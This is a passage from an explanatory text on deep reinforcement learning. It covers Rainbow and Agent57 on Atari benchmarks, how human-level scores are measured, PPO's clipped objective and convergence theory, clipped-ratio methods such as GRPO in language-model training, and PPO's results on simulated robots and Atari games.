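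Prioritised replay beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games and raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106%. The baseline is below the 93.5% reported above because these tests began from positions in a human expert's games, which the agent could not have memorised. Added to a tuned Double DQN, prioritised replay raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128% and roughly halved the training needed to match Double DQN. Part of its larger gain over plain DQN therefore overlaps with the gain from Double DQN.

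### Rainbow

By 2017 there were many such improvements, each with its own paper. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six of them in one agent. Besides Double DQN and prioritised replay, these were:

- Multi-step targets, here with three steps of real rewards, which let rewards affect earlier states sooner.
- A dueling network, which estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately and then adds them. Every transition can then improve the estimate of the state's value, whichever action the agent took.
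- Distributional learning, which predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns between −10 and 10 instead of a single average.
- Noisy networks, which add random noise to the weights in place of random actions. Training adjusts the strength of the noise, so the agent can explore more in some situations than in others.

The table gives median human-normalised scores over 57 games. The first column of scores comes from games that begin with up to 30 idle moves, and the second from games that begin at positions taken from an expert's play.

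| Agent | Idle start | Expert's positions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% |
| Prioritised Double DQN | 140% | 128% |
| Dueling Double DQN | 151% | 117% |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Some rows come from other papers, and each score comes from the agent's best version during training, so small differences mean little. Rainbow's lead is large, however, and it also learned much faster, matching DQN's final median after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. All agents scored lower when they started from the expert's positions, which suggests that they had partly fitted their play to their usual openings.

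Hessel and colleagues then removed one component at a time. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets reduced performance most, and the full agent beat both of these reduced versions on 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning was the next most important component, though its benefit appeared only after about 40 million frames. Noisy networks helped overall, but removing them caused large losses on several games and small gains on others.

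Removing the dueling network or Double DQN made little difference to the median. A plausible reason for Double DQN's small effect is that Rainbow's predictions cannot exceed 10, but the true returns often did, so the agent underestimated values and had little overestimation to correct. The ranking therefore applies to these six components in this combination, and a component that adds nothing to Rainbow can still add a lot to DQN. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also cites Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021), who argued that smaller test problems can reveal different interactions among the components.

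### Go-Explore and Agent57

Rainbow's noisy networks still left exploration largely to chance. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber introduced in 2018, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it does not have to rediscover the route each time. The archive resembles Hosu and Rebedea's saved positions, except that the program finds the positions itself. Go-Explore set a record on Montezuma's Revenge, but during training it relied on the game responding identically to identical moves. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that real tasks are seldom this predictable and that agents should be trained and tested under the same conditions.

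DeepMind's Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games with one set of settings. It builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which earns a bonus for novelty on top of the game's points. The bonus is high when the current screen differs from those the agent has seen in the same episode, and up to five times as large if the situation is also rare over all of training. An agent can therefore learn to explore Montezuma's Revenge before it finds its first key.

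However, seeking novelty can distract an agent from scoring points, and games differ in how much exploration they need. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount factor. For every episode, a selection algorithm chooses one policy, favouring those that have recently scored well while still trying others. Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate the value of novelty and the value of points, because one network struggled to represent both when one value was much larger than the other.

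The discount factor mattered most in Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the time taken, with a penalty for each missed gate. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to almost nothing, but at γ = 0.9999, the highest setting among the 32 policies, it keeps 90% of its value. An earlier agent became very unstable when it used that setting on every game, so being able to choose it for Skiing alone was an advantage.

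Agent57 passed the human reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The rest took much longer, with Skiing last at 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model, had a higher mean score than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%) but beat the reference on only 51 games and did no better than random play on Venture. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues argued that the average is a better measure of general ability when each game's score is capped at 100%. On that measure, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero about 90%.

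### What "human-level" means

The human reference is a stronger standard in some games than in others. In Skiing, the reference player covered 92% of the distance from random play to the best possible score, while in Video Pinball the 2015 tester barely beat random play. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual reference as a human with two hours of practice on the game, whereas the 2015 agent had 38 days.

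The 2015 agent's normalized scores, like the 2013 agent's on Pong, depend on which reference scores are used. The human tester scored 15,693 on Ms. Pac-Man in the list that van Hasselt and colleagues took from the 2015 DQN paper, but 6,952 in the table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, which also credits DeepMind's DQN team. Switching from the list to the table raises the 2015 agent's human-normalized score from 13% to 30% on Ms. Pac-Man and lowers it from 26% to 12% on Seaquest. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses a third set of scores, in which the human scored 6,371 on Alien instead of 7,128.

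Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using world records as the standard and found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record is 4,400%, compared with a median of about 200% for Rainbow. When they rescaled the scores so that the record is 100%, Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2% and beat the record on two games. After retraining under stricter rules, which included repeating the agent's previous action at random, Rainbow had a median of 2.6% and beat one record.

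Part of this gap comes from the time limit. Most papers stopped a game after 30 minutes, but people set the records over several hours of play. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long it is allowed to play. Toromanoff and colleagues concluded that the best published Atlantis score, 2.3 million points for PPO, was almost certainly a mistake, because nobody could reach it in half an hour. But removing the limit raised Rainbow's median only to 2.8%, so most of the gap remains.

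Their analysis of individual games points to specific weaknesses:

- In Bowling, a perfect game of strikes brings one large reward, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to knock the pins down one by one.
- In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected it until time ran out.
- In River Raid, shooting a fuel tank earns points at once, but flying over it refuels the plane and lets the game go on. Agents did not learn to refuel and soon crashed.

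A world record is a fair test of whether an agent is "superhuman", but a demanding one, because the record is a specialist's best attempt while the agent's score is an average over many plays. DeepMind's 2015 claim that DQN was "human-level" was more modest, meaning roughly that it matched a skilled player with a couple of hours' practice. DQN's scores support that claim on about half of the 49 games.

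### The benchmark since Agent57

Later agents have come much closer to the records. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Agent57's median score is 44% of the record, and the newer agent LBC's is 65%. LBC's mean is 77%, and no agent in the comparison averaged 80%. These scores are all far above Rainbow's 3% under similar rules, although Agent57 used hundreds of times more data than Rainbow.

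Much of the recent work has tried to reduce the amount of data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, a descendant of Agent57 that needed about 390 million frames instead of 78 billion to pass the human reference on every game. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared several agents after only 10 million frames, or about 46 hours of play. Their scores on Alien show how much the data budget matters:

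| Agent | Frames | Score on Alien |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 320 |
| DQN | 10 million | 925 |
| Rainbow | 10 million | 1,220 |
| MR.Q (model-free, 2025) | 10 million | 2,834 |
| DreamerV3 (model-based) | 10 million | 4,838 |
| MEME | 200 million | 41,049 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 3,094 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 83,683 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 252,890 |

None of the agents trained for 10 million frames reached the human reference for Alien, which is about 7,000. The two papers use different evaluation rules, but the difference is too small to explain gaps this large. With 100,000 training steps, or under two hours of play, the best median score reported in *Simulus* (2025) is 98% of the human reference over 26 games.

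Running the whole benchmark also takes a long time. Toromanoff and colleagues needed about a week on one graphics chip for each game, or more than a year of computing for all 61. Some researchers therefore test on three or ten games and estimate the median for all 57 with a weighted formula, as *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) describes. A small sample cannot show whether an agent fails completely on games like Montezuma's Revenge, a failure Agent57 was designed to avoid.

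Researchers now also use Atari to test models not built mainly for games. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results on all 57 games for two agents, JAT and PDF. PDF reached 833% of the human reference on Boxing but 26% on Alien, 2% on Beam Rider and 1% on Asteroids.

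## How does PPO limit each change to a policy?

PPO adjusts its policy directly, so after each batch of experience there is a tradeoff in how far to shift the action probabilities. Small shifts waste data, but a large one can ruin the policy, which then gathers poor data for the next update.

### The policy gradient

Consider a single decision. A policy with weights θ picks action a with probability π(a), and the action has the Q-value Q(a). The expected return is

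$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, Q(a)$$

Changing the weights changes only the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J becomes an average over the policy's own actions:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a)\, Q(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\, Q(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\, Q(a)\big]$$

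The agent can estimate this average by acting and recording the results. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π(a) makes action a more likely, so the update pushes up the probability of each sampled action in proportion to its Q-value.

If all the Q-values are positive, each update raises the probability of the action taken, even a bad one, and good actions gain overall only because their increases are larger. Subtracting the value of the state from each Q-value fixes this. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the effects of subtracting the same value for every action cancel out. The difference is called the advantage, and the update now raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

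In the earlier example, the agent tosses a coin between going left, which is worth 8.1, and going right, which is worth 5. Suppose one weight θ sets the probability of left to 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% at θ = 0. With Q-values, a sample of left contributes 0.5 × 8.1 = 4.05 to the gradient and a sample of right contributes −0.5 × 5 = −2.5, for an average of 0.775. With advantages, which are +1.55 for left and −1.55 for right, either sample contributes exactly 0.775. Both estimates are right on average, but the one from Q-values changes sign depending on the action sampled. A step of 0.1 times the average gradient raises the probability of left from 50% to 51.9%.

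Over a whole episode, the environment's own randomness does not depend on the weights, so it drops out of the gradient and only the policy's terms remain:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \hat{A}_t\Big]$$

PPO uses an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that using the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

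The same formula covers continuous actions. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced PPO, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) controlled simulated robots using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network outputs the mean μ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each torque, and training also adjusts the standard deviation σ. The gradient of log π with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ², so the update moves the mean towards a torque that did better than expected. If the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the agent draws a torque of 0.6, the gradient is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, which is then multiplied by the advantage. A negative advantage moves the mean away from 0.6. Torques that do better than expected also widen the distribution if they are far from the mean and narrow it if they are close.

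### Estimating the advantage

The agent doesn't know the true advantage, so PPO estimates it with the help of its critic, V. After each step, the agent can compare what it got with what the critic expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This difference is itself an estimate of the advantage, based on one real reward and the critic's opinion of everything after it. Adding γδ for the following step gives an estimate based on two real rewards, because V(s_{t+1}) cancels out, and so on. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of all these estimates, in which each extra step of real reward multiplies the weight by λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

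$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the critic values three successive states at 4, 5 and 3, the rewards are 0, 0 and 6, and the episode then ends. With γ = 1, the temporal differences are 1, −2 and 3. At λ = 0, the first action's advantage is 1. At λ = 1, it is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, which is the return of 6 minus the critic's prediction of 4. At λ = 0.5, it is 1 − 1 + 0.75 = 0.75.

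Choosing λ means trading bias against noise. At λ = 1 the critic serves only as a baseline, so its mistakes do not bias the gradient, but the estimate contains the randomness of every later action. At λ = 0 the estimate is much less noisy but carries the full bias from the critic's mistakes. More data can average out noise but cannot remove bias, which can leave training stuck at a poor policy. Schulman and colleagues (2015) point out that λ below 1 introduces bias only where the critic is wrong, whereas a discount factor γ below 1 introduces it even with a perfect critic if the goal is the undiscounted sum of rewards. They found that the best λ is much lower than the best γ.

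PPO usually cuts the sum off at the end of the recorded data. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that this puts all the weight meant for longer estimates on the longest one available. With λ = 0.95 and ten steps left, that estimate gets 63% of the weight. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 reduces this to about 8%. They made this change in a standard PPO implementation on Lunar Lander, counting the steps left until the actual landing or crash, and the agent learned substantially faster over 20 seeds (repeat runs that differ only in their random choices). Counting to a fixed limit of 1,000 steps made little difference. The gain may be smaller in other tasks, because the last actions before touchdown matter so much in Lunar Lander.

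### Why one batch cannot support many careless steps

The policy gradient is valid only for the policy that gathered the data, so strictly speaking the agent should collect a new batch after every gradient step, as the earlier algorithm A2C does. Gathering data uses the most resources in many tasks, so reusing each batch for several steps would help. But this often causes "destructively large policy updates", according to the 2017 paper "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms".

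With the log-probability objective, repeated optimisation steps can all but eliminate an action because of one noisy estimate. Suppose an action has probability 0.25 and, through bad luck, an estimated advantage of −2. It contributes −2 × log(0.25) = 2.8 to the objective. Cutting its probability to 0.01 raises the contribution to 9.2, and cutting it to 0.001 raises it to 13.8, with no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. Once the action is that unlikely, the agent rarely tries it and so gathers little data that could correct the mistake.

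Replacing the logarithm with the probability ratio removes part of the problem. The ratio is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Averaging ρ × Â over the old data gives the average advantage of the *new* policy's actions, since dividing by the old probability cancels out how often the old policy took each action. But the average still covers only the states that the old policy visited. A walking robot that starts to lean further forward will reach postures that appear nowhere in the batch, where the old advantages are unreliable. Maximising this "surrogate" objective without any limit also favours extreme policies, because the objective is highest when all the probability shifts to the recorded action with the highest estimated advantage.

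### TRPO's constraint and its cost

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor from 2015, limits how far the new policy may differ from the old one. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(old probability / new probability) over the old policy's actions. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and grows as they part. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, it is

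$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If σ is 0.5, changing the mean torque by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02, and the agent behaves almost as before. If σ is 0.05, the same change gives a divergence of 2, and most of the new torques fall outside the range of the old ones. A limit on the size of the weight change would not distinguish between these cases.

The justification is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on the old one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, give it in a form equivalent to

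$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\, A\big] \;-\; \frac{2\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where ξ is the largest average advantage, in absolute size, that the new policy has in any state. The first term is the surrogate objective, and the second is the price of evaluating the new policy on the old policy's states. As long as the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must be better.

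Taken literally, the bound allows only tiny steps. At γ = 0.99, the first term can be at most 100ξ, while the penalty is 19,800ξ times the square root. Improvement is therefore certain only if the KL divergence stays below roughly 0.00005, which for a Gaussian policy means moving the mean by about 1% of its standard deviation. TRPO drops the penalty and instead maximises the surrogate objective subject to a fixed limit δ on the average divergence:

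$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t\, \hat{A}_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})\big] \le \delta$$

According to the PPO paper, a limit is preferable to a penalty because no single penalty strength works well on every problem, or even throughout one training run.

Solving the constrained problem takes a lot of computation. TRPO approximates the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic, and the quadratic depends on curvature, meaning how each pair of weights jointly affects the divergence. A policy with two layers of 64 units for the Humanoid task has about 27,600 weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 760 million entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method to avoid writing out the matrix, but each update still takes repeated passes through the data. TRPO also doesn't work with networks that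 use random noise such as dropout, or networks in which the policy and the critic share weights.

### The clipped objective

PPO aims for a similar effect with ordinary gradient steps. Its objective for a recorded action is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the range and replaces it with the nearest limit outside. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy gave an action probability 0.25, and some gradient steps have moved it to 0.35 (a ratio of 1.4) or to 0.15 (a ratio of 0.6):

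| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.4 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | zero |
| 0.35 | 1.4 | −2 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | remains |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | +2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | remains |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | zero |

The gradient is zero once an action's probability has moved far enough in the right direction, for example when a good action has become 40% more likely or a bad one 40% less likely. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient pushes it back. Probabilities move the wrong way because the policy uses the same weights for every state, so an update that improves it in one state can make it worse in another.

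Taking the minimum preserves these corrections. If the objective used only the clipped term, a bad action that had become 40% more likely would also have a zero gradient, and the error would remain. The minimum also makes the objective a pessimistic estimate, never higher than the unclipped surrogate.

However, the objective has no lower bound when a bad action becomes much more likely, as *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out. If a rare action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the ratio is 100, so an advantage of −2 contributes −200, which is enough to dominate a batch.

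The ratio applies to the whole action, so for a robot with many joints, small changes in the policy for each joint can push the ratio outside the clipping range. If the policy sets each joint's torque independently, the ratio is the product of the joints' ratios. With 17 joints, making the recorded torque 2% more likely at each joint gives a ratio of 1.02^17, or about 1.4, which is well outside the range.

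Clipping removes the gradient that would push a sample's probability ratio further outside the range, but it does not keep the ratio inside. At the first gradient step every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect, and a large step can overshoot the range. Once a sample's gradient is zero, gradients from other samples can still carry its ratio further out, and the sample has no gradient of its own to pull it back. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, therefore say that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, and in practice ratios do leave the range.

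Even a ratio inside the range doesn't guarantee a small change in the policy. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, with three or more actions, the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large while the recorded action's ratio stays inside the range. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent recorded the first. If the new policy moves almost all of the third action's probability to the second, the recorded action's ratio is still 1, but the divergence grows without limit as the third probability approaches zero. This is an extreme case with a single sample, and a large batch usually contains some of the other actions.

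### The training loop

PPO repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current policy in several copies of the environment at once, for a fixed number of steps each, and records the states, actions, rewards and the probability of each action.
2. It uses the critic and GAE to compute an advantage for every recorded step.
3. It shuffles the recorded steps, splits them into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each minibatch. Then it reshuffles and repeats, for several passes (epochs) in all.
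4. It discards the data, and the updated policy becomes the old policy for the next round.

With common settings for simulated robots (2,048 recorded steps, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs), PPO takes 320 gradient steps per batch. It uses each recorded step ten times, compared with once in A2C and about 32 times in the 2013 version of DQN.

The gradient steps can train the critic along with the policy. The full objective is

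$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[L^{\text{CLIP}} - c_1 \big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S(s_t)\Big]$$

The squared term penalises wrong value predictions. S is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Rewarding it discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the squared term and the entropy term. In the 2017 ablation on simulated robots, the policy and critic were separate networks, which makes c₁ irrelevant, and the objective had no entropy term.

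The clip range limits how far the policy moves in a round. It also affects how reliable the direction of that movement is, because the data becomes a worse guide as the policy drifts away from it. Tan and colleagues separated these two effects by treating the weight change from one round as a single step and multiplying it by a constant. They first tuned ordinary PPO with 600 trials per task, then compared the methods on 14 tasks with 64 seeds each. Tuning the constant improved scores by 5 to 10% on the Brax tasks (simulated physics) and the Jumanji tasks (mostly puzzles and planning problems), but not on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Applying each round's change unscaled, as PPO does, is therefore a reasonable default but not the best choice everywhere.

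### The ablation

In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with other ways of limiting the update and with no limit at all. The main alternative was an adaptive KL penalty. After each round, the algorithm halves the penalty's strength if the divergence is well below a target and doubles it if the divergence is well above. The team ran each version on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds per task and a million steps per run. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, then averaged each version's scores over its 21 runs.

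| Limit on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four strengths | 0.72 |

The results strongly support limiting each change. Without a limit, the average score fell below that of random play, mainly because training on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, produced a policy far worse than the untrained one. Every version with a limit averaged at least 0.62.

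The case for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. The best clipped version scored 0.08 higher than the best version with a KL penalty, a smaller gap than the 0.12 between clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3. With ε = 0.3, clipping scored below both the best adaptive penalty and the best fixed one. The experiments used only three seeds per task, and the table doesn't show the spread between runs. The results do support ε = 0.2 as a starting point. The team kept that setting for its comparison with other algorithms, which PPO outperformed on almost all the continuous tasks.

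### What convergence theory proves

TRPO is based on a theoretical bound, though its practical version departs from it. PPO was introduced with a plausible argument and experiments, and for several years nobody had proved that it converges. The proofs that now exist each cover a modified or idealised version of the algorithm.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that a version of clipped PPO reaches the best possible policy. One result covers policies that store a separate probability for each state and action. It assumes that the true advantages are known and that training visits every pair infinitely often. Another covers two-layer neural networks, but the algorithm first searches for a better policy without a network and then trains the network to imitate it, whereas ordinary PPO adjusts the network directly. The gap to the optimum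 shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The clip range changes only the constant factor in this rate.

The same analysis suggests why PPO tolerates poor advantage estimates. The sign of the advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers the action's probability, and its size determines how much the sample counts. A critic is most likely to get the sign wrong when the true advantage is close to zero, and such samples hardly affect the update.

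Döring and colleagues studied the repeated passes over reshuffled data, which these proofs left out. They treat the first gradient step of a round as an exact policy gradient step and the later ones as increasingly biased, and prove that the bias grows at most in proportion to the distance from the old weights. With exact gradients, their bound on how far training is from converging has one term that shrinks as a round takes more steps and another that grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. More passes therefore help when the learning rate is too small but do harm when the policy drifts too far.

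Their theorem guarantees only that the policy gets close to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which need not be a good policy. Errors in the critic and the finite size of the batches limit how close it gets. Unlike PPO's clipping, theirs drops the gradient whenever the ratio is out of range, whatever the sign of the advantage. It therefore loses the gradient in the two cases in the table of ratios above where it would move the ratio back toward the allowed range.

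*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic in the analysis. The policy learns from the critic's estimates while the critic learns the values of a changing policy, so errors in each can worsen errors in the other. Su and colleagues prove that both settle down if the policy learns slowly enough relative to the critic, a condition that isn't needed at λ = 1. Their guarantee is also for a near-zero gradient, and the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/5), so a tenfold improvement takes about 316 times as many updates.

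One term in their bound is proportional to the KL divergence allowed in each round divided by the square of the clip range. Cutting the range from 0.2 to 0.1 at the same divergence quadruples this term, so a narrower range is not automatically safer. Actual training need not follow this pattern, because the result is only an upper bound. The theorem also assumes that the critic can represent the true values, that every relevant action keeps a minimum probability, and that the KL divergence stays within a set budget at every step. The team acknowledges that it does not cover PPO with unrestricted neural networks, which is what people run.

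### The clipped ratio in language-model training

PPO's clipped ratio is now also a standard tool for training language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward usually comes at the end, for example for a correct answer. PPO then needs a critic about as large as the language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the correct steps in a wrong answer, and PPO's clipping applies to each token separately.

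How much clipping matters depends on how often training reuses each batch. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that when the old and new probabilities come from the same weights, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. This happens when each batch is used for only one update. With more reuse, clipping may not be enough. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. GRPO with clipping became unstable at around 8 passes per batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. They replaced clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1. For a ratio of 1.4 and an advantage of +2, the gradient with respect to the ratio is zero under clipping. With the penalty, it is −2, which pulls the ratio back toward 1.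 Training stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy.

Other teams have kept the ratio but changed how they limit it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets the upper and lower limits at different distances from 1, according to *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026). The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models were trained without clipping, using a method that fits the logarithm of the ratio to the reward minus a baseline. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that clipping mainly reduces the number of samples needed when ratios get large, while a KL penalty towards a recent copy of the policy makes the optimisation manageable. In one example they constructed, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but plain policy-gradient training drives that probability close to zero while the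 average reward rises. A penalty towards the original model does not prevent this. Regularly moving the penalty's reference point to the latest policy does prevent it, at least for the simplified models in their proofs, which adjust a single layer on top of fixed features.

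## What has PPO achieved in simulated control and navigation?

In the 2017 PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with five other methods on seven MuJoCo tasks: two pendulum-balancing tasks, a reaching arm, and the moving figures Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The other five were TRPO, A2C, A2C with a trust region, a plain policy gradient with an adaptive step size, and the cross-entropy method, which samples many policies at random and then samples again around the best ones. Each run lasted a million steps, a little over two hours of simulated time on Hopper.

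The paper presents the results as learning curves. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, later read approximate scores off them for the four moving figures:

| Task | PPO | TRPO | A2C | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 110 | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| Hopper | 2,300 | 2,000 | 900 | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,900 | 0 | 1,000 | −400 |
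| Walker2d | 3,500 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

PPO leads by a wide margin on Walker2d and HalfCheetah and by a small one on Hopper, while TRPO is slightly ahead on Swimmer. Each task was run with three seeds, so the small differences mean little.

### Humanoids and obstacle courses

Schulman and colleagues also trained a three-dimensional humanoid on three tasks in Roboschool, another set of simulated robots. In the first, the figure only has to run forward. In the second, it runs towards a target that moves every 200 steps, or as soon as the figure reaches it. The third adds cubes that pelt the figure, which has to get up off the ground. For the two target tasks, PPO ran 128 copies of the environment for 512 steps each, so every round of updates used 65,536 steps, 32 times as many as on the smaller tasks. Training also narrowed the random spread of the torques from about 0.5 to 0.2, so the policy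 explored widely at first and moved more precisely later. The trained figure turns and runs for the new target when the old one moves. The team tested no other algorithm on these tasks, so the results show that PPO can control a complex body but not that it does so better than TRPO.

At about the same time, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained policies for three simulated bodies: a planar two-legged walker with 6 powered joints, a quadruped with 8 and a humanoid with 21. They used the version of PPO with an adaptive KL penalty and ran many workers in parallel. Each episode had a newly generated course of hurdles, gaps, walls, platforms or rough ground, and the policy received the height of the terrain ahead as well as readings from the body's joints.

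The reward was mostly forward speed, with small extra terms such as a penalty for large torques, and it stayed essentially the same on every course. Although it had no term for jumping or crouching, the walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk around. Such skills are hard to learn if every obstacle is difficult, because the agent must clear one by chance before it can learn from the result. Heess and colleagues tested this by training a walker on hurdles that gradually got taller, and it improved faster than one trained on a random mix of low and high hurdles.

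Training on hurdles also tended to make the walker and quadruped steadier when the team changed the friction, slope or motor strength. The humanoid was less reliable, with results that varied a lot between seeds with identical settings, and some runs settled on strange gaits.

### Atari: faster learning, lower final scores

PPO also works with discrete actions. Schulman and colleagues ran it on 49 Atari games for 40 million frames, a fifth of what the 2015 DQN agent used, with three runs per game. They compared it with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses old experience from a replay memory, as DQN does. This table gives the number of games on which each method came first:

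| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

The first measure favors fast learning and the second favors a good final policy. PPO therefore tended to learn faster, while ACER more often ended with the better policy. Win counts don't show the size of the gaps, and some were very large, in PPO's favor or ACER's. PPO finished with 9,929 points on Kangaroo, where the other two scored 50 or less, and it was the only one to score at all on Enduro and Freeway. ACER scored 37,802 on Gopher against PPO's 2,933. All three scored 0 on Venture, and PPO had the best average on Montezuma's Revenge, at 42.

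Schulman and colleagues concluded that PPO performs about as well as ACER and is much simpler. The final scores are somewhat less favourable to PPO than this conclusion suggests, but PPO is much simpler, since it needs no replay memory.

### Linear policies and random search

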